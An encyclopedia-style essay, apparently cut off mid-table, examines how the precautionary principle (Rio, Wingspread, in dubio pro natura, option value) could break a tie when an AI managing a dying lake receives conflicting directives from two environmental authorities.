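# The precautionary principle as a tiebreaker between conflicting environmental mandates

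## The precautionary principle and the problem of two conflicting directives

The precautionary principle is a family of rules in environmental law and policy based on the idea that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off protection against serious harm. These rules are much harder to apply when two environmental authorities want opposite things than when one body faces one threat. Suppose a lake is dying and nobody fully understands why. A water authority orders the AI system that manages the lake to add large amounts of iron acetate, a chemical that some scientists expect to save it. A wildlife agency forbids the treatment because it would harm land animals that drink there. The AI's operators have told it to settle such conflicts by precaution. Both authorities act for the environment, so an instruction to protect nature does not settle the conflict.

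The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson published the lake example in 1997, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reproduces it. Hansson's version has a single decision-maker, with no AI or rival authorities. It is still difficult, because two well-known decision rules lead to opposite choices when applied to the numbers Hansson put on the outcomes. The two authorities add a further difficulty, since the AI must disobey one of them however it interprets the science.

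### Two wordings of the principle

The English name translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a term from 1970s environmental law. The principle's most quoted form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (June 1992), which directs states to apply a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not treat "lack of full scientific certainty" as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

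A stronger text followed in January 1998, when thirty-two scientists, activists, treaty negotiators and scholars agreed on a statement at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting, and the full statement is in its *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under the statement, people should take precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof. The process must be "open, informed and democratic", include the parties the decision may affect, and cover the full range of alternatives, "including no action".

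The Rio and Wingspread versions of the principle differ in strength. The Rio Declaration rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay but leaves other reasons available, such as cost. The Wingspread Statement goes further and says that precautionary measures should be taken despite the uncertainty.

Neither the governments at Rio nor the Wingspread group said how bad the harm must be, how much evidence is enough, or which measure to take. The economist Alan Randall, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reduced precautionary principles to a form with three blanks: given evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, apply a remedy more potent than R. The governments at Rio set T as "serious or irreversible" but defined neither word. For E, they did not require full certainty but set no minimum, so it is unclear whether a bare suspicion counts. For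 R, they asked only that measures be cost-effective. The Wingspread text sets no threshold of seriousness and describes the remedy only as "precautionary measures".

These gaps affect which agency the principle supports at the lake. The death of the lake is a serious harm on almost any view. The harm to the land animals is less serious in Hansson's example, and it is unclear whether it meets the Rio threshold. If it does not, Principle 15 supports the water authority. Under the Wingspread statement, both harms count, and the burden of proof seems to favour the wildlife agency, because adding a chemical is an activity and the water authority is its proponent. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, who carries that burden depends on the status quo. If the water authority had already been dosing the lake for ten years, it could argue that stopping was the new activity and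 that the wildlife agency should prove stopping safe.

Each side can also cite a word in Principle 15. The water authority can cite "postponing", because its opponents are using doubt about the cure as a reason to delay it. The wildlife agency can cite "irreversible", because nobody can take the iron acetate back out of the lake or out of the animals that have drunk it. (The permanence of the dose is an assumption added here to Hansson's example.) The agency's argument needs an extra step, because irreversibility in Principle 15 helps define which threats call for measures, not which measures to choose. The agency has to add that the principle also applies to a remedy that itself threatens irreversible damage, which seems a fair extension.

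The same two ideas appear together in the literature around Wingspread. In *The Precautionary Principle*, Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues (1998) explained precaution with the adage "First do no harm", but also wrote that when there is good reason to suspect a danger, "we should act to prevent harm". They thought that slowing down to learn more is sometimes the best alternative, yet Joel Tickner insisted in the same newsletter that "not acting is a decision". These ideas conflicted little for them because their main concern was toxic chemicals. When a factory wants to release a suspect substance, stopping the release both avoids doing harm and prevents it. At the lake the two aims conflict, because the harm is already under way, its cause is unknown, and the only available measure does some damage of its own.

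### Mandates, directives and three readings of precaution

A *mandate* is an authority's standing legal duty or power to act. A *directive* is a specific instruction it gives under that mandate. The water authority's mandate might be to keep lakes in good condition, and its directive is to add iron acetate to this one. Two mandates can overlap for decades without conflict, until the authorities issue two directives that nobody can obey together.

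A *tiebreaker* is a rule that applies only after the ordinary reasons for preferring one directive have run out. If one authority outranks the other or has exceeded its mandate, for example, or if the evidence clearly favours one course, there is no tie for the precautionary principle to break. The drafters at Rio and Wingspread had in mind a choice between protection and delay, or between protection and some profitable activity. Using the principle to choose between two kinds of protection extends it beyond its intended purpose.

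On the *protective reading*, using precaution to break the tie means following the directive that protects the environment most, even if that requires drastic intervention. The legal maxim *in dubio pro natura*, "in doubt, favour nature", expresses a related idea. On this reading, if the death of the lake is the greatest potential harm, the AI should add the chemical.

The *restraint reading* is that precaution favours the least irreversible action. The AI should therefore hold off, because a dose is permanent, while it can still treat the lake next month if the lake lasts that long.

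On the *procedural reading*, precaution governs how someone makes a decision but does not determine the result. This position is established among philosophers, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it in a separate category from principles for choosing an action. In the lake case, it would require the AI to set out the uncertainties, look for alternatives to both directives and involve the people and agencies with a stake. It would not determine whether the AI should add the iron acetate.

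### Systems that already act on ecosystems

An *environmental AI* here means an AI system with power to act on an ecosystem. A model that forecasts algal blooms but leaves the response to a ranger does not count. Cantrell, Martin and Ellis (2017), in *Designing Autonomy*, asked whether a deep-learning system could look after wild places without direct human intervention. The Harvard Graduate School of Design described their proposal as a "wildness creator", a machine that would learn from its surroundings and counteract human influence on them. A published reply, *‘New Wilderness’ Requires Algorithmic Transparency* (2018), made openness about the algorithms a condition of any such scheme.

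The machines now in the field do much narrower jobs, and most control pests. An early one was COTSbot, an underwater robot for coral reefs. According to *Eliminating invasive reef species*, from the Queensland University of Technology, it could find crown-of-thorns starfish by camera and inject them with bile salts, with little human involvement after launch.

The Felixer, an Australian trap for feral cats, kills in the open landscape. It detects a passing animal with laser sensors and an AI camera. If the software classifies the animal as a cat, the trap fires a gel containing the poison 1080 onto its fur, and the cat swallows the poison while grooming. Reardon-Smith (2025), in *The bush turkey among the cats*, watched rangers use the device and recorded how much work it needs. Early units had no AI camera and looked for a cat-like shape moving in a cat-like way. They fired at koalas, wallabies,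 lambs and bush turkeys. Practitioners now generally run the upgraded trap in camera-only mode for several months at each new site, and switch on the poison only when it has stopped mistaking other species for cats. This is precaution of a modest, practical sort, and it comes from the rangers. (Many native animals also tolerate 1080, which makes a mistake less costly than it sounds.)

Use of the trap is spreading. The Northern Territory Government's *Cutting edge technology used in the fight to protect native wildlife* describes how staff flew twelve units by helicopter into a national park to protect a critically endangered rock-rat and a vulnerable rock-wallaby. Page's *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* describes a trial in Western Australia that ran for just over twelve months across 2025 and 2026. Cat activity fell where the traps stood, but scientists are still working out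 what that means for wildlife. Removing resident cats may let neighbouring cats or foxes move in, so even a trap that never misidentifies an animal could have unintended effects.

Norway has tested a gentler machine on pink salmon, a Pacific species that has invaded its northern rivers and that the government wants to remove without harming native fish. The County Governor of Troms and Finnmark's *4th International Seminar on Pink salmon in the Barents region* (2025) includes a report on three prototype gates that engineers tested in three rivers in August and September 2025. A fence guides every fish into a tunnel, where a camera films it and software identifies the species. The gate then lets native fish swim on and diverts pink salmon into a holding cage. The company FISHBIO helped build one of the three, and FISHBIO's *AquaSort project* reports that after adjustment it identified species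 with over 99% accuracy, trapped pink salmon with more than 97% efficiency, and reduced handling of native fish by 94%. On the restraint reading, the difference between this gate and the Felixer matters because a person can release a native salmon caged by mistake, but nobody can take back poison that a Felixer has fired.

Water management is closer to the lake example, because the goals themselves conflict. Much of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions earn the most reward. Kåge, Milić and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning applications in water resource management*, reviewed 40 articles and found that these programs learn mainly in simulations and that moving them to real operation is still a challenge. A typical design is *MARLIN* (2025), a method for running a network of reservoirs with four goals: safety, supply, ecology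 and efficiency. For safety, the program incurs a penalty, weighted by the flood risk to populated areas, whenever a reservoir rises above its safe level. The counterpart for forests is *BoreaRL* (2025), a simulator that its developers say is not a ready-to-use tool.

In such designs the reward is a list of numbers, one for each goal, and a utility function turns the list into a single score. The simplest is a weighted sum:

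u = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄

Here each r is the reward on one goal, and each w is the importance someone has assigned to that goal. Whoever sets the weights settles the conflict before the program opens any sluices. The AI at the lake has no agreed weights, because its two authorities disagree about what they should be and perhaps about who has the right to set them.

Some software also doses water with chemicals. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a 2026 product that continuously adjusts chemical dosing. However, it is used in treatment plants rather than lakes, and operators keep manual control.

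None of the systems described above receives orders from two agencies and chooses between them. The Felixer's software has to tell a cat from a wallaby, and the Norwegian gates have to tell one salmon from another. People deal with the legal questions beforehand, often in some detail. CISS's *Feral cat management tool*, guidance from Australia's Centre for Invasive Species Solutions, notes that legislation restricts Felixers in some jurisdictions and that only authorised persons may receive or use the poison capsules. The trap has room for twenty cartridges, but according to PestSmart's *Felixer grooming traps* (2020), the national regulator allows only ten at a time unless monthly servicing is impractical. Software might be able to weigh two directives, but nobody has given these machines that task.

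When mandates have conflicted, officials have so far negotiated. At Lake Mendocino in California, one dam serves both flood control and water supply, and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography reports that the agencies involved signed a revised manual with new rules for operating it. The river Tana, on the border between Norway and Finland, is closer to the case of the dying lake. Norway built a large weir there, without AI gates, to stop pink salmon. Preliminary tracking in 2025, which the County Governor of Troms and Finnmark published, suggested that the weir's fence caused an extra 12–25% loss among young Atlantic salmon migrating to the sea, in a river where the native stock was already declining. In the preface to the same volume, two Norwegian officials raised both the wildlife agency's worry, that control measures could damage the species they are meant to protect, and the water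 authority's worry, that opponents could use the lack of data on the invasion as an argument against acting. The Norwegian and Finnish authorities agreed in advance on rules for particular risk scenarios, including when to make openings in the trap, and met online every week through the summer to check whether any had arisen.

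## The view that precaution favours the most protective directive

The protective reading starts from the same worry the Norwegian officials had, that missing data would become an excuse for not acting. Its supporters see the precautionary principle as a response to a repeated failure in environmental policy. Somebody notices early signs of harm, but the authorities wait for proof, and by the time they have it the damage is done. On this view, citing precaution as a reason to do nothing gets the principle backwards, because its purpose is to stop officials from using doubt to justify inaction.

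### A duty to act

In *Third Leg of the Tripod*, a chapter on international law, Trouwborst compares the principle to a tripod whose legs are a threat of harm, uncertainty about it, and action. Trouwborst argues that the principle would mean nothing without the third leg. The argument relies on the word "postponing" in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. If states may not use uncertainty as a reason to delay a measure, they may not use it as a reason to drop the measure either, which amounts to a duty to act. Some treaties make this explicit. The parties to the 2001 South-East Atlantic Fisheries Convention agreed not to use poor information as a reason for "postponing or failing to take" conservation measures.

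Trouwborst also cites scholars who consider the duty to act central to the principle. Borgers called the duty to take protective measures its core. Ebbesson described the core as the understanding that measures must be taken once there is reason to suspect harm, and DeFur and Kaszuba listed the duty to act as one of three basic elements. Cameron and Abouchar wrote of a "positive obligation to terminate the harm" once a threat is grave enough. Hey thought policymakers should make sure they err on the side of too much protection. Trouwborst also cites two exceptions, a Belgian advisory council that wrote only that authorities *can* take measures and a trade agreement with similarly permissive wording. He supports the view himself and his list is not a survey of the field, but the mandatory wording of most treaties is independent evidence for it.

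In Trouwborst's account, a state need not take precautions against trivial harm, may act against a threat of significant harm, and must act against a threat of serious or irreversible harm. There must also be "reasonable grounds for concern", which means more than a theoretical possibility but less than proof. These grounds need not be scientific. Trouwborst imagines a river where dead fish appear days after a new factory starts discharging waste. Nobody has studied what the waste does to fish, and experts need several weeks to find out. The authorities suspend the factory without waiting for the results, and Trouwborst thinks they are plainly entitled to do so.

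These conditions suggest one way to break the tie at the dying lake. If the death of the lake would be serious or irreversible, and the harm to the land animals would be only significant, then the threat to the lake creates a duty, while the threat to the animals creates only a right. An AI that gives duties more weight than rights would follow the water authority and add the iron acetate. This extends Trouwborst's scheme, which concerns what states owe under international law, but it lets the protective reading settle at least some conflicts.

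However, when officials close a factory to protect a river, they act by making other people stop doing something. A duty to act can therefore be a duty to restrain others, and most of the law behind the protective reading fits that description. Dosing a lake is a different kind of act, and supporters need a further argument to extend the protective reading to it.

### The maxim *in dubio pro natura*

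The maxim "in doubt, favour nature" seems at first to supply that argument, because it gives decision-makers a default. An early use came in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in a 1977 treaty to build dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary suspended work on parts of its share in 1989 and later abandoned one dam, citing dangers to its water and ecology. The court held that Hungary had not been entitled to do either, because the dangers were neither well enough established nor imminent.

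In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Herczegh*, Herczegh (1997) rejected the view that the danger from the planned Nagymaros dam was too distant. More than 500 wells downstream met about two-thirds of Budapest's need for drinking water, and Herczegh was sure that the dam would erode the river bed that fed them. The judge argued that calling this danger too distant meant Hungary should have finished the dam and waited for the wells to dry out. Herczegh described states' duty to act as "an obligation of prevention and not merely of reparation."

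Herczegh stated the maxim a little later in the dissent, when he turned to a reservoir at Dunakiliti that might have polluted the groundwater. The damage there was less certain and further off. Czechoslovakia's interests in the reservoir were financial and in theory easy to compensate, while Hungary was trying to protect its ecological balance. Herczegh ended this comparison with the maxim and did not explain it further.

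That dispute set nature against money, which makes it easier than the conflict at the lake. The maxim also favoured stopping work. Herczegh stressed that the suspension was provisional and that Hungary had kept the installations in good condition, so the more protective choice was also easier to undo. Even so, he thought the threat at Dunakiliti only partly excused Hungary. Stoppani's *In Doubt, Favour Nature* calls the dissent the earliest explicit international reference to the maxim (the post dates the case to 1977, the year of the treaty).

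The best-known text, the World Declaration on the Environmental Rule of Law, came almost twenty years later. A congress of environmental lawyers held under the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) adopted it in Rio de Janeiro in April 2016. Principle 5 requires courts, agencies "and other decision-makers" to resolve doubtful matters in the way "most likely to favour the protection and conservation of the environment", and to prefer the alternatives least harmful to it (IUCN, 2016). The phrase "other decision-makers" is broad enough to cover an AI, though the drafters presumably had people in mind. Principle 4 adds a more active duty to take measures that "protect and restore ecosystem integrity". According to a closing note, the declaration is not a formally negotiated outcome and does not necessarily reflect the views of any state represented at the congress.

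### What courts have done with it

National judges had begun using the maxim earlier. Olivares and Lucero (2018), in *Contenido y desarrollo del principio in dubio pro natura*, trace it in Costa Rica to a 1995 ruling of the Constitutional Chamber. For years the chamber treated it as another name for precaution, though it gradually stopped requiring that the threatened harm be grave or irreversible. By 2017 the maxim was flexible enough to support both a duty to abstain and a duty to act. In April of that year the chamber held that an administration that cannot be sure an activity is harmless must refuse to authorise it, or stop it. In August it held that the maxim required immediate action, in a case about a fishing boat that had lost its fuel subsidy after officials caught it fishing in a wildlife refuge.

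Elsewhere in Latin America, most of the cases concern building projects that would affect a wetland or a forest. *Comentario sobre el Principio de Estrasburgo no. 32 (iii)* (Cafferatta, 2023) describes how Argentina's Supreme Court recognised the maxim in 2019, in a case about a waterside housing development on a protected wetland. Mexico's Supreme Court had relied on it in 2018 against a proposed "ecological park" in Tampico that would have damaged a coastal wetland. The Mexican court went further than most, holding that in any environmental conflict the interpretation that favours conservation must always prevail. Colombia's Constitutional Court has used the maxim inconsistently, sometimes applying it to doubts about what a law means and sometimes treating it as equivalent to precaution. Chilean claimants have also invoked it, but Olivares and Lucero found that in the two cases they examined,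 the tribunal rejected the claims without developing the maxim.

Brazil and Ecuador have rules that come close to a tiebreaker between authorities. In Brazil, according to Olivares and Lucero, the maxim helps settle environmental conflicts between federal, state and local bodies in favour of the one whose legal powers allow it to protect the environment better. When two laws compete, the more restrictive one prevails, so a state may prohibit what federal law permits. Ecuador's 2017 environmental code requires officials to apply whatever most favours nature when information is missing, the law has gaps or rules contradict each other. This nearly fits the situation of an AI with two conflicting directives under Ecuadorian law, although the code covers conflicts between legal provisions rather than between individual orders.

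There are few examples outside Latin America. Sihombing, Sintara and colleagues, in *Application of the Principle of in Dubio Pro Natura by Judges*, study an Indonesian Supreme Court decision against a company licensed to operate in the Leuser Ecosystem, where such exploitation is not allowed. In April 2021, Pakistan's Supreme Court upheld a provincial ban on building or expanding cement plants, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *D. G. Khan Cement Company v. Government of Punjab*. The judgment, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Top court renders climate justice*, combined in dubio pro natura with the precautionary principle. Under this approach, judges should order the necessary protective measures even when the science is uncertain, and should resolve water disputes in the way most likely to conserve water and the ecosystems that depend on it.

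This practice is too limited to bind every country. Customary international law binds states without a treaty, but it exists only where practice is widespread, representative and consistent, and where states follow it because they believe the law requires it. Stoppani concluded in June 2026 that *in dubio pro natura* does not yet qualify, mainly because examples outside Latin America are scarce. She reports that other scholars see a regional custom emerging there. In the meantime, judges can use the maxim to help interpret treaties, particularly those whose purpose is conservation. She confines it to doubt about the law's meaning that remains after the ordinary methods of interpretation have failed. Because it applies only after those methods fail, the maxim is a tiebreaker, but a modest one, since it helps a judge choose between readings of a text and does not allow the judge to go beyond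 the text.

### How protection can become drastic

The rulings above stopped projects, upheld prohibitions, withdrew a benefit or made someone pay. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice came nearest to ordering work on an ecosystem. In 2012 it held that a landowner who had cleared native vegetation could have to both restore the land and pay compensation. The statute joined the two remedies with "or", which the court read as "and". Restoring vegetation is not drastic, but the protective reading can lead to drastic action in a few steps of argument, most of which Trouwborst supplies.

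The argument starts from a duty to act against serious or irreversible threats. The response must be proportionate, so the graver and more likely the harm, the more rigorous the measure must be. It must also be effective, so a gentle measure that will probably fail does not fulfil the duty. When it is unclear which measure to choose, the decision-maker should err on the side of environmental protection. Suppose a lake is close to collapse and only a large chemical treatment has a real chance of saving it. Waiting would breach the duty and a smaller dose would be ineffective, so the most invasive option is also the most protective.

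Applying precaution to destructive measures has precedent. Under 2002 guiding principles on invasive species, which Trouwborst quotes, uncertainty about an invasion's effects is no reason to postpone "appropriate eradication, containment and control measures". Eradication means killing animals or plants, often in large numbers, and is irreversible for those killed. On this reasoning, a government could deploy a trap like the Felixer as a precaution before scientists had settled how much damage the cats were doing. Some people similarly defend geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as a precaution against catastrophic warming.

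A grave threat does not always justify a drastic response, because likelihood also matters. In 1990 the US Congress reasoned that a large asteroid was extremely unlikely to hit the Earth but would have enormous consequences if it did, and it authorised two studies. Trouwborst treats this as a proportionate precaution, although an impact could have wiped out millions of species.

An AI would need to apply this limit carefully. If it obeyed whichever directive was said to prevent the worst outcome, each authority would have a reason to describe its own threat in the most alarming terms. The requirement of reasonable grounds would filter out pure speculation, but it is easy to meet when the grounds need not be scientific or quantifiable. The water authority could probably meet it with a plausible story about the lake's collapse. The AI would then have to judge how likely the collapse was and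 how likely the iron acetate was to prevent it, and the scientists disagree on both questions.

### Protective of what?

Even with good answers to those questions, it may be unclear which directive is more protective, since each authority can truthfully say that its own is. The Brazilian rule works because one can usually rank the competing laws from lax to strict, but the two directives at the lake do not share such a scale. An AI that applied the Brazilian preference for restrictive rules anyway would probably side with the wildlife agency, whose directive is a prohibition. The best-developed legal version of the protective reading would then lead to restraint.

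Environmental law as a whole does not provide the missing scale. Stoppani points out that environmental treaties lack a unified objective, since some aim at conservation and others at sustainable development or resource management. Human rights lawyers have a similar maxim, which favours the interpretation kinder to the right-holder, but the right-holder is usually easy to identify. When the conflict is between two ecosystems, or between an ecosystem and an animal population, a rule to favour nature does not determine which of them to favour.

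Trouwborst acknowledges that a change may help one species and hurt another, and that wind turbines kill birds while reducing the use of fossil fuels. In such cases Trouwborst would compare the species' global conservation status, the trends in their numbers and the vulnerability of the populations affected. The extent and duration of the harm also matter, as does scarcity. In a dispute over land reclamation, a lawyer for Malaysia argued that damage becomes more serious as less remains to be damaged. So the water authority has the stronger claim if the lake holds the last population of some fish and the land animals are common, but the wildlife agency has the stronger claim if the animals are the last of their kind and the region has a hundred similar lakes.

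This is a good reply in cases like those two, but it relies on an ordinary comparison of harms rather than on precaution, and an AI should make that comparison before it looks for a tiebreaker. If the comparison produces a winner, there is no tie to break, and the protective reading may be redundant. If it does not, because the losses are equally grave or because nobody can rank harm to a lake against harm to a herd, the protective reading may give no guidance, since neither directive can be identified as the most protective.

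Supporters of this view have one remaining defence, which applies when a tie arises from uncertainty rather than from equal value. The two directives might look equally good on average, while only one guards against a small chance of total loss. Supporters could say that precaution means giving extra weight to the graver harm, even when it is less likely, which would break the tie without a new ranking of lakes and herds. This position is coherent, but it goes beyond Trouwborst's scheme, in which gravity and likelihood jointly determine the response, so that a grave but unlikely harm and a milder but likelier one can call for equally rigorous measures. Supporters would have to justify the extra weight for gravity separately, and the AI would still need to know which loss is graver.

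### The rest of Principle 5

The text that supporters like to quote raises another difficulty. Stoppani reproduces the first sentence of IUCN's Principle 5, which is about favouring protection. Under the second sentence, actions "shall not be undertaken" when their potential harm to the environment is disproportionate or excessive compared with their benefits. Cafferatta gives both sentences as parts of one principle, and together they look much less like a mandate for drastic intervention.

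The second sentence sets a test for actions but not for inaction. As with the burden of proof in the Wingspread statement, the water authority, not the wildlife agency, has to meet it. Similarly, under the older *World Charter for Nature* (1982), which Trouwborst quotes in part, activities likely to cause irreversible damage are to be avoided. An activity likely to pose a significant risk "should not proceed" if its potential effects are not fully understood. This wording was probably meant for development projects, but it also fits a chemical treatment with uncertain side effects.

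A supporter of the protective reading can answer that proportionality may also favour the treatment. If the treatment would save the lake, the benefit is very large and may justify some harm to land animals. The IUCN text prohibits harmful actions only when the harm is excessive. The preference for the "least harmful" alternative can also favour the water authority if the AI counts the death of the lake as a harm of doing nothing. The duty to restore ecosystems in Principle 4 gives some support to counting it that way.

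This answer is persuasive when the benefit is reasonably sure, but weaker at the lake, where the treatment could fail and still harm the animals. An AI cannot call a harm proportionate to a benefit that may never arrive. Trouwborst's own requirements support this objection, since a measure has to be likely to achieve its purpose, and European judges applying precaution choose the least restrictive effective measure. They had burdens on people and trade in mind, but the same reasoning extends to burdens on animals. On a more careful protective reading, the AI should follow the directive that averts the graver harm by the mildest means likely to succeed. To obey the water authority on that basis, it would need evidence that the iron acetate works and that no gentler treatment would.

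## The view that precaution favours the least irreversible action

Nobody has that evidence in the lake case, but somebody might in a year or two, and the restraint reading is based on this possibility. Waiting and dosing might each turn out to be a mistake, but the AI could correct only the mistake of waiting, and only if the lake had survived. Supporters think this difference justifies the risk of waiting.

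### Paying to keep a choice open

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) built a version of the precautionary principle on this idea and named it the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or how likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In finance, an option is a right, but not a duty, to do something in future. Someone who owns land with gold under it, for example, can leave the gold alone while mining costs too much and start digging if the cost falls. Regulators buy their option by taking a precaution now, and what they give up need not be money. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) described this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

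American law already takes irreversibility into account. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve. For some years, several appeals courts also presumed that environmental damage was irreparable and readily granted injunctions to stop it. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in 1987, though it added that environmental injury is often permanent or at least long-lasting. Judges therefore have to weigh irreversibility case by case.

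The economic argument is older. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or clear-cut it when the authorities cannot yet assess the costs and benefits. They argued that because logging would destroy the forest for good, it is worth paying something to wait for the missing information, and that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be "adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails". The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher later set out three conditions for the argument: the costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible. When all three hold, the reversible alternatives should be assigned extra value, which economists call option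 value.

### Option value, step by step

Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, defined option value as the gain from not developing now and so being able to learn about benefits that development would rule out. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gave a formal version with two periods. In the first, a decision-maker either preserves an ecosystem or alters it. The decision-maker then learns the facts that were uncertain, but can choose again in the second period only if the ecosystem was preserved.

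Suppose the decision-maker preserves the ecosystem at first. Let P be the later value of continuing to preserve it and A the later value of altering it then. Both depend on facts that are still unknown. E stands for the average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. In this simplified notation, Traeger's definition is:

option value = E[max(P, A)] − max(E[P], E[A])

The first term is the expected result for someone who learns the facts and then picks the better course. The second is the expected result for someone who has to pick one course on today's information. The first can never be smaller, because a person who learns something can always ignore it. Option value is therefore zero or positive, and it is zero only when no possible finding would improve the choice. (Traeger calls it "quasi-option value", to distinguish it from a related measure in the theory of investment.)

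Someone who alters the ecosystem at once gains nothing from later information, because there is no choice left to make. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares altering the ecosystem now with never altering it, so it leaves out an advantage of waiting. In Traeger's model, altering it now is better only if:

net benefit of acting now > option value + value of a later chance to act without new information

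The last term is there because a good project postponed today is still available next year, even if nobody has learned anything, so waiting can be right even when a project looks profitable. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays back either 4 or nothing, with equal odds. The expected profit is 1, but waiting is better if a gain next period is worth more than two-thirds of the same gain today.

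Traeger's equations depend on whether anyone can undo a step, not on why someone takes it, so the argument applies both to Arrow and Fisher's loggers, who wanted timber, and to the water authority, which wants to save a lake. The same model covers a company deciding whether to invest. The restraint reading therefore extends to protective interventions more easily than *in dubio pro natura* does, since that maxim gives no guidance when both sides favour nature.

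The option value argument can break a tie when two directives come out exactly even on a calculation that ignored option value and only one of them is irreversible. Any positive option value then favours the reversible directive, so the AI does not have to measure it. If the calculation already included option value, the tie is real and the argument adds nothing. If both directives are irreversible in some way, the AI has to know how much option value each one would destroy, which is a much harder problem.

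### Lost flexibility and unique losses

In a sense, everything is irreversible. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back. Permanence alone is also a poor reason for precaution, since even losing a wisdom tooth is permanent. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, suggested that environmentalists have two more specific ideas of irreversibility in mind.

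One sense of irreversibility comes from economics and concerns lost flexibility. An action is irreversible if it removes options that people might want after learning more. The other sense comes from environmental ethics and concerns the loss of something unique. When people call the extinction of a tiger species irreversible, they partly mean that nothing could replace it and that they do not value it in the way they value money. People trade such things off against other goods all the time, so Sunstein did not mean that they are infinitely valuable. But a river rebuilt in an artificial channel would lack the original's history, even if it carried the same water. Fisher and Krutilla compared this to art, where suspicion of forgery can destroy most of a painting's market value even if critics cannot agree on whether it is genuine.

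These two conceptions can rank the same pair of actions differently. Suppose an AI can treat a polluted lake with a permanent chemical dose or flush it by diverting a nearby stream. The dose would rule out other treatments, and a study due next year may show that one of them is better, but the lake is one of a hundred like it. The operators could shut off the diversion at any time, but it would dry out a small marsh that holds the only known colony of an orchid. Botanists have studied the orchid for decades and are unlikely to learn anything that would change anyone's view of its worth.

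If irreversibility means lost flexibility, the dose is the more irreversible action, because it would make forthcoming information useless. Losing the orchid would count as an ordinary cost, possibly a very large one, but would destroy little option value because there is little left to learn. If irreversibility means the loss of something unique, the diversion is clearly worse. The AI therefore could not apply an instruction to take "the least irreversible action" until somebody specified which kind of irreversibility they meant.

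Sunstein thought that each conception suits different problems, with option value fitting climate change best and uniqueness fitting extinction. He also noted that only option value leads to a definite policy, paying more for precautions. Uniqueness calls for a certain way of thinking about a loss but does not determine what to do. This is a serious limitation for a tiebreaker, so the restraint reading relies mostly on option value, even though uniqueness may be closer to what people care about.

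### Why the reading usually favours leaving things alone

Doing less is often the least irreversible action, because damage to an ecosystem can be very hard to repair. Fisher and Krutilla's best example is the geysers of Yellowstone National Park, which could remain a spectacle or supply steam for power stations. Congress could reverse a decision to protect the geysers by repealing a law, but using their steam for power would eventually lower the underground pressure until they stopped, and no technology could restart them.

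Even a structure that engineers can remove may leave permanent effects. A dam traps sediment, and changing water levels can make the banks of its reservoir collapse, as happened at the Brownlee Reservoir on the edge of Hells Canyon in the western United States. If the owners later remove the dam, a different ecosystem grows on the altered ground. In the Arctic, stripping the plant cover lets the sun thaw the frozen soil, and the resulting erosion worsens over time. A clear-cut forest may need centuries to return to its original state, and some of its animals may never come back. Fisher and Krutilla accepted that ordinary landscapes in wetter climates recover faster, especially if visitors are content with something that looks roughly like the original.

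These examples come from industry and development, and a conservation measure might be gentler. Fisher and Krutilla found changes to soil and rock harder to repair than changes to plants and animals. They did not study chemical treatments of lakes, but a chemical that settles into a lake bed seems closer to a change in soil and rock. Repair is also harder when people do not understand how a system works, because they cannot know what it would take to restore it.

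Projects also become harder to stop once they have started. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, made this point in 1989 when he defended injunctions against agencies that had not properly studied the environmental effects of their plans. Officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than to abandon a new one, so a study that arrives late may change nothing. An AI might not share the officials' reluctance, but the authority that had paid for half a treatment probably would.

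### Irreversible spending and irreversible damage

The main objection, which comes from the same branch of economics, is that protection can be irreversible too. If a company installs filters or scraps working machines to meet a new rule and the pollution turns out to be harmless, it cannot recover the money, which economists call a sunk cost. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, mentions fishing fleets as a standard example of equipment that owners cannot easily put to another use.

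Pindyck describes two opposing effects in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (working paper 1998, journal article 2000). Sunk costs are a reason to delay protection until more is known, while permanent environmental damage is a reason to act early, because early action brings what Pindyck called a "sunk benefit". Option value theory supports both conclusions, so it does not by itself favour either.

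A simple example in Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows what decides between them. A society can spend $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year, either now or in ten years. Each ton of accumulated pollutant does $20 of harm a year at present. In ten years that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal odds, and about 2% of the pollutant decays each year. On an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, acting now has a net benefit of $0.5 billion. Waiting is slightly better, however, because the society would then spend the money only if the harm turned out to be high. Pindyck then changed one assumption at a time:

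| Assumptions | Cost of acting now rather than waiting ($ billion) | Benefit of acting now rather than waiting ($ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
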